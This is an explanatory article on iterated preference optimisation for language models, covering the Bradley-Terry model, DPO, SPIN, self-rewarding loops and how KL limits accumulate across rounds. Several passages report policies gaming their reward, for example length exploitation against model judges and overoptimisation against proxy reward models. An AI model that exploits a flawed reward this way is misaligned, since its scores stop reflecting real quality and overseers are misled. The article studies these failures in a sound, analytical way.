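# Iterated preference optimisation and overfitting from imbalanced preference data

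## Preference data and the objectives trained on it

Iterated preference optimisation trains a language model in repeated rounds. In each round, the model writes several responses to each prompt in a set, people or programs compare or grade those responses, and a training step makes the better ones more probable. The updated model writes the responses for the next round. *Lecture 6* of Lambert's course on post-training (the training that follows a model's first pass over large amounts of text) describes many rounds of feedback and optimisation as the modern practice.

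Because the model writes its own training data, the balance of good and bad answers depends on how good the model already is. If it gets nearly every question right, or nearly every question wrong, it may produce only a handful of the rarer kind of answer. It can then memorise those few examples without learning what separates good answers from bad. When and how badly this happens depends on the training objective.

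### Policies, pairs and rewards

For the prompt "What is 17 × 24?", the response "408" is right and "398" is wrong. A language model gives every possible response a probability, and researchers call this probability distribution a policy, written π(y | x) for response y to prompt x. Suppose the model initially gives each of these two answers a probability of one half. A real model spreads its probability over a vast number of strings, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.

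A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, describe the source of such data with four components: a distribution of prompts, a generator for each of the two responses, and the probability that the judge prefers one response to the other. Whoever collects the data picks the first three, and the people or system doing the judging determine the fourth. In an iterated loop, the model being trained usually generates both responses, so both generators change whenever the model does.

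A reward model is a network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number, higher for better responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard recipe for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a reward model, in three phases. Developers first fine-tune a model on good examples, then collect preference pairs from it and fit a reward model to them, and finally use reinforcement learning to raise the policy's reward while keeping it close to its starting point, the reference policy π_ref. The reference policy stays fixed in the standard recipe, but some iterated methods replace it each round.

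### The Bradley-Terry likelihood

To fit a reward model one needs a link between rewards and choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons:

P(a beats b | x) = exp(r(x, a)) / [exp(r(x, a)) + exp(r(x, b))] = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. If "408" has reward 1 and "398" has reward 0, the probability that "408" wins a comparison is e / (e + 1), or about 73%, so a judge who follows this model prefers "398" the other 27% of the time. A reward gap of 2 raises the probability that the higher-reward answer wins to 88% and a gap of 5 raises it to 99.3%, but no finite gap makes the outcome certain.

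The Bradley-Terry model makes a fairly strong assumption about how consistent judges are, which real judges may not meet. Zhang and Ranganath give the example that if A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.7, A must beat C with probability of about 0.778, because the odds multiply (1.5 × 2.33 ≈ 3.5, and odds of 3.5 to 1 are a probability of 77.8%).

Fitting the rewards means choosing them so that the observed labels become as probable as possible, or equivalently minimising the negative log-likelihood:

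L(r) = − average over pairs of log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course slides, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences, in which each comparison pushes the rewards by the observed outcome minus the predicted one. If 1,000 judges compare the two answers and 731 pick "408", then at a gap of 1, each of those 731 labels pushes the gap up by 0.269 and each of the 269 dissenting labels pushes it down by 0.731. The upward and downward totals are equal, so the fit settles there. If all 1,000 judges had picked "408", no label would have pushed the gap down.

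The likelihood depends only on differences between the rewards of responses to the same prompt. Adding the same number to all of those rewards leaves every predicted probability unchanged, so rewards of 1 and 0, 11 and 10, or −4 and −5 fit the labels equally well. Rafailov and colleagues prove this for any shift that depends only on the prompt, and also prove that such a shift does not change the best policy under the objective below. Comparisons within prompts therefore carry no information about whether an answer is good in absolute terms. Two wrong answers, one slightly less wrong, can have the same reward gap as a right answer and a wrong one. These comparisons also do not put the rewards for different prompts on a common scale, except through whatever the network generalises from one prompt to another.

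### The KL-regularised objective and its optimum

With a reward in hand, the simplest plan would be to train the policy for the highest possible score. It would then write "408" every time, which is fine if the reward is right. But a reward model is an estimate, and its accuracy is best on responses like those it was fitted to. The usual objective therefore charges the policy for moving away from the reference:

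maximise over π: E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E stands for the average over responses drawn from π. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average over those same responses of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they separate. The weight β sets the strength of the KL penalty, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to π_ref. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate and preserves variety, so that the policy does not collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

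In the running example, with β = 1, a policy that stays at 50/50 scores 0.5. One that always writes "408" earns the full reward of 1 but pays log 2, about 0.69, and scores 0.31. A policy that writes "408" 73% of the time earns 0.73, pays 0.11 and scores 0.62. No policy scores higher, and the proof takes a few lines. First, put both terms under one average:

maximise E[ r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) ]

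Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum, and writing r/β as log exp(r/β) folds the reward into the logarithm:

minimise E[ log( π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)) ) ]

This looks like a KL divergence between π and the expression beneath it, except that the expression does not sum to 1 over responses. Dividing it by its sum, Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), makes it a proper distribution:

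π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π_opt) − log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when its two distributions are identical (Gibbs' inequality). The best policy is therefore π_opt, which is the reference probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and normalised.

For the running example the two weights are 0.5 × e = 1.36 and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which normalise to 73% and 27%. This 73% is a different quantity from the earlier one. Before, it was the chance that a judge prefers "408", and now it is the chance that the trained policy writes it. They coincide because the reference is 50/50 and β is 1. In general, with two answers, the odds of the better one are its reference odds times exp(gap/β), and the results vary a great deal:

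| β (reward gap of 1) | Better answer at 50% in the reference | Better answer at 1% in the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 99.6% |

A right answer that starts out rare stays rare unless β is small. But a small β would also raise the probability of a wrong answer just as much if the reward model overrated it by the same amount. An answer with a reference probability of exactly zero stays at zero whatever its reward.

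### From the optimum to DPO

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real model, because it sums over every possible response. RLHF gets around this by searching for the optimum with reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues found a shorter way, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy to preference pairs and needs no separate reward model. Take the logarithm of the formula for π_opt and solve it for the reward:

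r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The awkward term β log Z(x) is the same for every response to the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry probability depends only on differences. So on substitution it cancels:

P(a beats b | x) = σ( β log(π_opt(a | x) / π_ref(a | x)) − β log(π_opt(b | x) / π_ref(b | x)) )

The right-hand side no longer contains a reward. Put the policy in training in place of π_opt, take the negative log-likelihood of the labels, and the result is the DPO loss:

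L_DPO = − average over pairs of log σ( β log(π(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x)) − β log(π(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x)) )

The quantity β log(π / π_ref) is the implicit reward, and the difference between the implicit rewards of the two responses in a pair is the margin. According to the Stanford slides, DPO is Bradley-Terry maximum likelihood applied to log-ratios of policies. Any problem that can arise in a Bradley-Terry fit can therefore arise in the policy itself.

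At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so the margin is zero and the loss is log 2. For the earlier 1,000 comparisons, the loss is lowest at a margin of 1. With β = 1, the policy reaches that margin at a 73/27 split, since log(0.731/0.5) − log(0.269/0.5) = 0.38 + 0.62 = 1. This is the same result as RLHF. With β = 0.1, the default that Rafailov and colleagues used in most of their experiments, the same margin requires a log-ratio difference of 10, and the policy ends up writing "408" 99.995% of the time, even though the judges disagreed with each other in more than a quarter of cases.

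DPO's equivalence with RLHF holds if the policy can represent any distribution over responses, which a network with a limited number of parameters cannot do. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, give an example with three responses whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter, which can only make the first response more likely by making the second less likely. If most comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO raises the probability of the first to match those labels. This lowers the probability of the second response, the best of the three, and the average reward falls below that of the untrained policy. This happens even with unlimited data and labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The example does not show how often real training runs have this problem, because a one-parameter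 policy is much simpler than a language model and the analysis assumes a large β. It does show that the number of times each pair appears in the data can determine which policy DPO returns, even when no label is misleading.

### Overfitting, overoptimisation and drift

People often use one word for three different failures of these objectives. They have different causes and call for different checks.

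A model overfits the comparisons when it matches the labels it was trained on but does badly on new ones. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) analyses an abstract version of the following case. A third answer, "418", has the same true reward of 0 as "398". The data contain 1,000 comparisons of the first two answers, but only one of the first with the third. With probability 0.27, that one comparison favours the wrong answer. The reward model then ranks "418" first because of one bad label, and the other 1,000 comparisons cannot correct the error because they do not involve "418". Maximum likelihood can then always improve the fit by rating "418" still higher, without limit, a flaw that variants such as identity preference optimisation (IPO) try to curb. Full-size reward models show a milder form of the problem. In earlier work cited in the paper, the loss on held-out comparisons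 began to worsen after a single pass through the data.

Overoptimisation happens one step later, when the policy is optimised against a proxy reward past the point where the true objective stops improving. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human judgement. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller proxy models on 90% of those pairs, then optimised policies against the proxies. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The gold score followed d(a − b·d) when they picked the best of n samples by proxy score, and d(a − b·log d) under reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy and a and b are fitted constants.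 The first curve peaks at d = a/2b, after which further optimisation lowers the gold score. They fitted this curve on n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000. In their reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty acted much like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

DPO has no separate proxy reward model, but it can still overoptimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the overoptimisation formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO-type methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score.

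How far a policy can safely be optimised depends only weakly on the number of comparisons behind the reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a ceiling on the true gain that grows as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, raising M from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, against 57.1% for a straight line in M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the flattening is more certain than its exact shape. If the formula holds, this 500-fold increase in comparisons raises the ceiling by about 40%, and each doubling justifies only about 0.7 more units of KL. The theory also assumes that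 the pairs were chosen without knowledge of the rewards. A loop that trains on one round's labels and then samples the next round's pairs breaks that assumption, and Aouad and colleagues leave such adaptive collection to future work.

Zhu and colleagues' example shows how the first failure can lead to the second, since a policy optimised against the bad reward model will settle on "418". The second failure can also occur without memorised labels. In one of their checks, Gao and colleagues trained reward models for four passes over the data instead of one and saw no change in the gold score, while a single pass over four times as much data improved it substantially. The proxy reward models lacked information that repeated passes over the same data did not supply.

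Drift can occur even when every label is correct and the reward is exactly right. A model trained on multiplication may get better at multiplication but worse at translating French, which the reward doesn't measure. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that the KL divergence between the trained and original models, measured on the new task, strongly predicts how much the model forgets elsewhere, across training objectives and settings. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found more forgetting after supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates given answers, than after reinforcement learning, where it learns from its own samples. This is some reason to expect less drift from loops that draw new samples each round.

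The same KL divergence is thus used to measure both overoptimisation and drift, which is probably why people confuse the two, but it cannot distinguish between them. Gao and colleagues note that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases the divergence without changing the proxy or gold scores. They also note that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while increasing the divergence only slightly.

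## How repeated rounds of sampling and training are built

Written out in full, one round of a preference loop runs as follows:

1. Choose a set of prompts.
2. Sample N responses to each prompt from the current policy.
3. Grade the responses, or compare them with one another.
4. Form preference pairs from the results.
5. Train on the pairs to get a new policy.
6. Decide which data, which starting model and which reference policy the next round will use.

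With N = 4, a model might answer "What is 17 × 24?" with "408", "398", "408" and "418". A program marks the two 408s right and the others wrong. The developers then pair right answers with wrong ones, and a DPO step makes "408" more likely. In the next round, the new model might answer "408" three times out of four.

Developers can reuse the same prompts every round or write new ones. Reuse is convenient when the prompts are problems with known answers, but a model that already solves those problems has little to learn from them. The number of responses sampled per prompt, N, matters most when one kind of answer is rare. If the model gets a question right once in 50 attempts, the chance of sampling at least one right answer rises from 8% with 4 samples to 45% with 30. Developers can also raise the sampling temperature, which flattens the model's probabilities and makes its responses more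 varied.

### Where the labels come from

People can judge almost anything they can read, including answers that no program can check. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers chat with a model and pick the better of two replies at each turn. Such labels are noisy and slow to collect. Researchers at Anthropic, the AI company behind the project, agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes new human labelling in every round as effective but expensive.

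A reward model can label any number of new responses cheaply. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) used one in their open recipe because open-source groups usually cannot afford repeated human feedback. They trained preference models on a mixture of public datasets and used these in place of human annotators. This risks overoptimisation because every round optimises against the same errors unless someone retrains the reward model.

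The policy can also grade its own responses. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, prompted a model to score each response out of 5. The same model agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs with one wording of the scoring prompt and 26.6% with another.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simpler form of self-grading, in which a response's reward is log π(y | x), the log-probability the model gives it. If the model writes the wrong answer, "398", 60% of the time and the right answer, "408", 40% of the time, the wrong answer gets the higher reward. With β = 1 and the current model as the reference, the KL-regularised optimum is a policy that writes "398" 69% of the time. If the model had started with 60% on "408", the right answer would have risen to 69% instead. The paper cites experiments in which this reward beat trained reward models on reasoning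 tasks, which is plausible where a model's most likely answer is usually right.

For problems with known answers, a program can grade the responses. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) gave a response a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the stored one and 0 otherwise. This check takes little compute and works equally well however much the policy changes. But it doesn't assess the reasoning, so a response that reaches the right answer by luck also passes. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a random guess passes 25% of the time.

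### How to form pairs

Once responses are graded, they have to be paired. One option is to pair the best response with the worst, which gives one pair per prompt, with the widest gap in score. Another is to pair random good responses with random bad ones, up to K pairs. Pang and colleagues did this by going through the lists of right and wrong answers together, returning to the top of a list when it ran out. A third option is to pair every good response with every bad one.

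These rules treat a lopsided prompt very differently. The table gives the results for 30 samples and K = 10:

| Pairing rule | 2 right, 28 wrong | 15 right, 15 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | 1 pair | 1 pair |
| Good against bad, up to 10 pairs | 10 pairs, with each right answer in 5 | 10 pairs, with no answer in more than 1 |
| All combinations | 56 pairs, with each right answer in 28 | 225 pairs, with each right answer in 15 |

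Using all combinations gives the most pairs, but they all come from the same 30 samples. In this example, it also gives evenly split prompts four times the weight of lopsided ones, unless the developers correct for it. On the lopsided prompt, both of the larger rules repeat the same two right answers many times, so the model may memorise them.

If all 30 responses are right, or all are wrong, a rule that needs one good and one bad response can't form a pair. A rule that pairs the best response with the worst can still form one if the grades are finer than right and wrong, but it may then pair two bad responses or two good ones.

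### What passes to the next round

At the end of each round, the developers have a new policy and a set of preference pairs sampled from the old one. They can discard those pairs or combine them with pairs from later rounds. The newest pairs show the model's current mistakes. Keeping the old pairs makes the dataset larger and more varied, but some of them correct mistakes the model no longer makes.

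Each round of training can start from the latest policy or from the original model. If it starts from the latest policy, the effects of every round accumulate in the weights, including any damage. If it starts from the original model, earlier rounds influence the new policy only through their data and any reward model trained on it.

General descriptions of iterative DPO differ on whether the reference policy stays fixed or changes each round. *LegalDrill* (2026), which applies the method to legal reasoning in small models, defines the reference as fixed and draws new data each round from the current model or a stronger teacher. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) gives as standard an algorithm that replaces the reference with the latest policy each round. The KL penalty applies to the total distance from the original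 model if the reference is fixed, but only to the latest round's change if the reference is updated each round.

### Loops that rely on a judge

Anthropic's version, iterated RLHF, began with a 52-billion-parameter language model. Crowdworkers compared its replies, and Bai and colleagues used the comparisons for the reward-model and reinforcement-learning phases. They call their reward models preference models. The KL penalty towards the initial policy had a weight of only 0.001, and they suspected it was unnecessary.

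Next they had the crowdworkers compare replies from the trained policies. They added these comparisons to all the earlier ones and trained new preference models and policies on the pool, starting again from the initial model. They repeated this about once a week for roughly five weeks. The final pool contained 44,000 helpfulness comparisons from the initial model and 22,000 from the trained policies. Another 52,000 came from an intermediate stage in which a preference model picked the best of several samples, usually 16.

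The labelling task became harder as the replies improved. The final preference model predicted the crowdworkers' choice 74% of the time on replies from the initial model, 70% on replies from the intermediate stage and 67% on replies from the trained policies. Bai and colleagues worried that reinforcement learning narrows a policy's range of replies, which would make each new batch of comparisons less varied, so they deployed several versions of the policy at once.

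Yuan and colleagues replaced the crowdworkers and the preference model with the policy itself. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of grading. A separate, fixed model wrote new prompts. For each prompt, the fine-tuned model wrote four responses and graded each one three times. The researchers averaged the grades, paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest, and discarded the pair if the two scores were equal. This gave 3,964 pairs for a first round of DPO and 6,942 for a second.

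With GPT-4 as the judge, the model from the first DPO round beat its predecessor on 55.5% of test prompts and lost on 11.7%. The model from the second round beat the first round's by 47.7% to 12.5%. The model also became slightly better at grading, although it had received no new grading examples. It agreed with human rankings on 78.7% of pairs before DPO and 81.7% after the second round. However, the average length of its responses rose from 1,092 to 2,552, and Yuan and colleagues say that this may explain some of the wins. A judge that favours long answers would produce the same win rates even if the responses had improved in no other way. In a small human evaluation, raters also preferred the later models, but the raters were Yuan and colleagues themselves, and they used 50 prompts.

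### Loops that rely on known answers

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduces self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which needs no judge. The model writes its own response to each prompt in a dataset that already contains good responses. The dataset's response is always the chosen one and the model's the rejected one. The loss has the same form as DPO's, with the previous round's model as the reference.

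Chen and colleagues derive what one round does if training reaches the exact minimum of this loss. Writing p_data for the distribution of responses in the dataset, the new policy is

π_new(y | x) ∝ π(y | x) · (p_data(y | x) / π(y | x))^(1/β)

Suppose 90% of the dataset's answers are "408", compared with 50% of the model's, and β = 2. The model's share rises to 75%, 84% and 87% over three rounds, and it stops changing when it matches the dataset's. With β below 1, the formula takes the model past the dataset's share. At β = 0.1, which Chen and colleagues used before their last round, the exponent is 10, and the model would write "408" almost every time at the exact minimum. A short training run may not come near that minimum. Chen and colleagues raised β to 5 for the last round because the model was close to convergence.

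The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on the dataset. The researchers sampled responses to 50,000 prompts each round, and from the second round onwards they also kept the pairs from the previous round. Over four rounds, the average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 60.80, 62.12, 62.97 and 63.16, so the gain per round fell from 2.66 points to 0.19. Another pass of ordinary fine-tuning on the dataset lowered the score to 57.23.

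SPIN trains the model to match a fixed set of responses, so it can't be expected to make the model's responses better than those. The fixed responses came from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues written by OpenAI's models, although Chen and colleagues describe the responses as human. SPIN also doesn't check whether the model's own responses are good. If the model's explanation of why 17 × 24 = 408 is as good as the dataset's, the loss still treats it as the rejected response.

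Pang and colleagues avoided this by using only the stored final answers and letting the model write both sides of almost every pair. They started from the chat version of Llama 2 70B and trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems with about 7,500 for training. In each round, they sampled 30 solutions to every problem from the model and formed 10 pairs per problem, 55,000 to 60,000 in total. They included the dataset's human-written solution among the right answers so that a problem the model never solved could still yield pairs. Each round started from the previous round's model, used it as the reference, and trained only on the newest pairs.

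They also added a term to the DPO loss:

L = L_DPO − α · log π(chosen | x) / length of the chosen response

The DPO loss can fall even as the chosen response becomes less likely, because the loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' log-ratios. Suppose training halves the probability of the chosen response and cuts that of the rejected one to a hundredth. The difference in log-ratios is log 0.5 − log 0.01 = 3.9, which at β = 0.1 gives a margin of 0.39 and lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.52. The lost probability has gone to responses outside the pair.

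The added term, a negative log-likelihood weighted by α, rewards a higher probability for the chosen response itself. Its gradient also stays constant as the margin grows, while DPO's shrinks. At β = 0.1, DPO's gradient on the chosen response's log-probability has a magnitude of 0.05 when the margin is zero and less than 0.001 when the margin is 5. With α = 1, the value Pang and colleagues used, the added term contributes 0.01 for a 100-token response at any margin.

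After one round on the same GSM8K pairs, accuracy was 73.1% with the term and 61.8% without it. The rejected responses also mattered. When Pang and colleagues fine-tuned on the chosen responses alone, accuracy reached only 65.2%, and the probability of the rejected responses rose almost as much as that of the chosen ones.

They ran the same loop on ARC-Challenge, which consists of multiple-choice science questions, and on MATH, which consists of competition problems. These are their test accuracies from 2024:

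| Benchmark | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 55.6% | 73.1% | 78.0% | 81.1% | 81.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8% | 84.8% | 86.2% | 86.7% | not run |
| MATH | 12.5% | 17.7% | 19.9% | 20.8% | not run |

The absolute scores are well out of date. *SIRI* (Wen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) raised a model with only 1.5 billion parameters from 82.4% to 88.4% on MATH500, a 500-problem selection from MATH. The comparisons between training methods are still informative because every result came from the same starting model. The gains shrink each round here too, and on ARC the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 to 5,000 over three rounds because the model gave too few wrong answers.

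The four designs make different choices about what to carry over:

| Design | Training data in a later round | Starting model | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated RLHF | All comparisons so far | Initial model | Initial model |
| Self-rewarding | Newest pairs | Previous round's model | Main text does not specify |
| SPIN | Newest pairs and those from the round before | Previous round's model | Previous round's model |
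| Iterative reasoning preference optimisation | Newest pairs | Previous round's model | Previous round's model |

### Fresh samples or a fixed dataset

Repeated sampling takes time and money, and the alternative is to collect one set of pairs and train on it once. The theoretical argument against this alternative is that DPO constrains the policy only on responses that appear in the data. Kim and colleagues prove that once a policy minimises the DPO loss, moving probability from responses in the data to responses outside it leaves the loss unchanged, as long as the ratios between the probabilities of the responses in the data stay the same.

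Suppose the reference policy writes "408" and "398" 45% of the time each and "418" 10% of the time, and the data include comparisons of only the first two. With β = 1 and labels that favour "408" by 73% to 27%, one policy that minimises the loss writes the three answers 66%, 24% and 10% of the time. Another writes them 7%, 3% and 90% of the time. Both have the same loss, up to rounding, so further training on the same pairs would not favour either. A new round of sampling from the second policy would produce "418" 90% of the time, and the labels would then show that it is wrong.

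A related reason to collect new data in loops with a reward model is that the reward model becomes less reliable once the policy writes better responses than the ones used to fit it, as *RLHF Deciphered* notes. Bai and colleagues saw signs of this when they split their comparisons in half, trained a preference model on each half, and optimised a policy against one of them. The two models agreed at first, but after about 150,000 training samples, the one used to train the policy gave it higher scores than the other did.

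The best-controlled evidence for fresh data comes from the same project. Bai and colleagues trained one policy on 44,000 comparisons of the initial model's replies, and another on an equally large set split evenly between the initial model, the intermediate stage and the later policies. All other settings were the same, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. Since the datasets were the same size, the difference must come from which replies the crowdworkers had compared, or from how well they compared them. Bai and colleagues say the crowdworkers probably improved during the project, which would have helped the second policy. The result also doesn't show that the data must come from the exact policy in training, because most of the mixture came from other models.

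Results from two of the later designs favour more rounds, but the reason is less clear. On GSM8K, Pang and colleagues found that one round with twice as many pairs reached 74.8%, while two ordinary rounds reached 78.0%. Chen and colleagues found that extra passes over SPIN's first-round data never matched the result of a second round. In both cases the second round changed the reference policy as well as the samples, so the gain could come from either change. *AIPO* (2024) kept the total amount of training data constant, varied how much went into each round, and also found that several rounds worked better than one. It names the changes in samples and reference policy as likely causes.

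The main evidence against repeated rounds comes from the same experiments. In *AIPO*, more training steps in the iterated setting led to significant length exploitation, where the policy produces longer responses because they get higher ratings. This can eventually lower performance and end the gains from further rounds. The response lengths in a fixed dataset don't change, but in a loop, training on the longer responses that the judge prefers can lead the policy to write still longer ones in the next round. The problem is most likely when a model judges the responses. It should be milder when an automatic check scores the final answer, because length then earns no credit.

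Fresh samples also can't provide a right answer if the model never writes one. If the model fails a problem 30 times out of 30, only an outside source can supply the preferred answer, as the human-written solutions did on GSM8K. The computing time needed for sampling is only a modest drawback. In SPIN, generating a round's responses took 1.45 hours on eight GPUs, while training took 4.32 hours in the first round and 8.64 in later ones. Collecting new labels from people costs much more than sampling.

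The samples are fresh only at the start of each round. Pang and colleagues made up to 5,000 updates before sampling again, so by the end of a round the policy was training on responses from a noticeably different model. For this reason, Wen and colleagues class both this method and SPIN as off-policy, in contrast to reinforcement learning that keeps drawing new responses as the policy changes. Shorter rounds narrow the difference. *AIPO* settled on 20,000 pairs per round in batches of 256, or about 78 updates per pass over the data.

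## What the KL penalty limits when the reference policy changes each round

SPIN and iterative reasoning preference optimisation replace the reference policy after every round, so their objectives don't limit the total distance from the original model. Small changes in each round can add up to a large one. If each round reaches its optimum exactly, we can calculate the total change from the formula for that optimum.

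### Why T rounds at β equal one round at β/T

Write π_0 for the original policy and π_T for the policy after T rounds, and suppose the reward r never changes. Each round's best policy is its reference multiplied by exp(r/β) and normalised, so the first two rounds give

π_1(y | x) ∝ π_0(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

π_2(y | x) ∝ π_1(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ∝ π_0(y | x) · exp(2r(x, y)/β)

The sign ∝ means "equal up to a factor that depends only on the prompt", which is why the normalising sums drop out. Every further round multiplies by exp(r/β) once more. By induction,

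π_T(y | x) ∝ π_0(y | x) · exp(T · r(x, y)/β) = π_0(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/(β/T))

The last expression is the optimum of a single round that starts from π_0 with a KL weight of β/T. For example, ten rounds at β = 1 produce the same policy as one round at β = 0.1.

In the running example, "408" and "398" start at 50% each, the reward gap is 1 and β = 1. Each round multiplies the odds of "408" by e:

| Round | Probability of "408" | KL from the previous policy | KL from the original policy |
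|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.067 | 0.328 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.031 | 0.502 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.012 | 0.603 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.005 | 0.653 |

A developer who monitors only the divergence from the current reference sees it shrink towards zero and may conclude the policy has barely moved. The five per-round divergences add up to 0.23, about a third of the true distance of 0.65.

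The gap between the two measures can be much larger. The penalty is zero if the policy stays at its reference, so a round changes the policy only if the reward gained is at least as large as the penalty, which is β times the round's KL divergence. The sum of the per-round divergences therefore can't exceed the total gain in reward divided by β, which is 0.5 in this example, even after a million rounds. The limit on the divergence from the original policy depends instead on the best answer's initial probability. It is log 2, or 0.69, if that probability was 50%, and log 100, or 4.6, if it was 1%.

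This extra distance is useful when the right answer is rare. An answer that starts at 1% rises to 2.7% in the first round, and then to 6.9%, 17%, 36% and 60%. The effect of errors in the reward grows in the same way. Suppose the model writes "408" 90% of the time and "418" 10% of the time, and a faulty reward model rates "418" half a point above "408". With the same modest penalty in every round, "418" rises to 15% after one round, 58% after five and 94% after ten.

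The identity needs an unchanged reward. If the reward differs between rounds, the rewards add up in the exponent:

π_T(y | x) ∝ π_0(y | x) · exp((r_1(x, y) + … + r_T(x, y))/β)

If the reward model's errors were independent in each round, the true reward gap would grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T, while the errors would grow only in proportion to √T. This is an argument for retraining the reward model between rounds. In practice, the retrained models share much of their data and architecture, so their errors overlap and the benefit is smaller. If the reward model stays fixed and β varies, the values of 1/β add up, so four rounds at β = 0.4 are equivalent to one at β = 0.1.

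In some loops, the reward changes between rounds by design. In SPIN, the effective reward shrinks to zero as the model comes to match the dataset. When a model grades its own answers by log-probability, the reward gap between them grows instead, because at β = 1 each round squares the odds. The wrong answer that rose from 60% to 69% in one round reaches 84% and then 96% in the next two, faster than it would under the β/T rule.

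### Fixed and mixed references

With a fixed reference, the optimum is π_0 multiplied by exp(r/β) in every round. The probability of "408" reaches 73% in the first round and stays there, at a KL divergence of 0.11 from the original policy. Fresh samples in later rounds can still bring the policy closer to that optimum, but they don't change the optimum. If the developers replace the reference only occasionally, the exponent grows with the number of replacements, not the number of rounds.

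Between these cases lies a reference that follows the policy part of the way. One version is a geometric mixture, with weight α on the current policy (unrelated to the α that weights the extra term in Pang and colleagues' loss):

reference for the next round ∝ π_t(y | x)^α · π_0(y | x)^(1−α)

Let ℓ_t be the log-odds of "408" over "398" after t rounds. Taking logarithms turns the update into simple arithmetic:

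ℓ_(t+1) = α · ℓ_t + (1 − α) · ℓ_0 + gap/β

Each round adds gap/β and keeps a fraction α of what earlier rounds added. The total added is therefore gap/β times the geometric series 1 + α + α² + …, which approaches 1/(1 − α). The policy settles at ℓ_0 + gap/(β(1 − α)), the same result as training once with a KL weight of β(1 − α).

| α | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Limit | KL from the original at the limit |
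|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed reference) | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 82% | 87% | 88% | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 73% | 86% | 97% | 99.3% | 0.65 |
| 1 (replaced each round) | 73% | 88% | 99.3% | 100% | 0.69 |

With an α of 0.8, the policy eventually settles where five full replacements of the reference would take it, whereas further full replacements would keep moving it.

### When the reward depends on the samples

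So far, the reward has depended only on the response. Chen, He and colleagues (2026; not the group behind SPIN) drop that assumption in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*. They study identity preference optimisation (IPO), in which a response's reward is its chance of beating a response drawn from the sampling distribution. When the model supplies the samples, the reward therefore changes as the model improves.

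They write the size of each update as an inverse KL weight, η = 1/β, so a larger η means a bigger step. For one prompt with a finite list of responses, their update is

π_(t+1)(i) ∝ π_t(i)^α · π_0(i)^(1−α) · exp(η · w_t(i))

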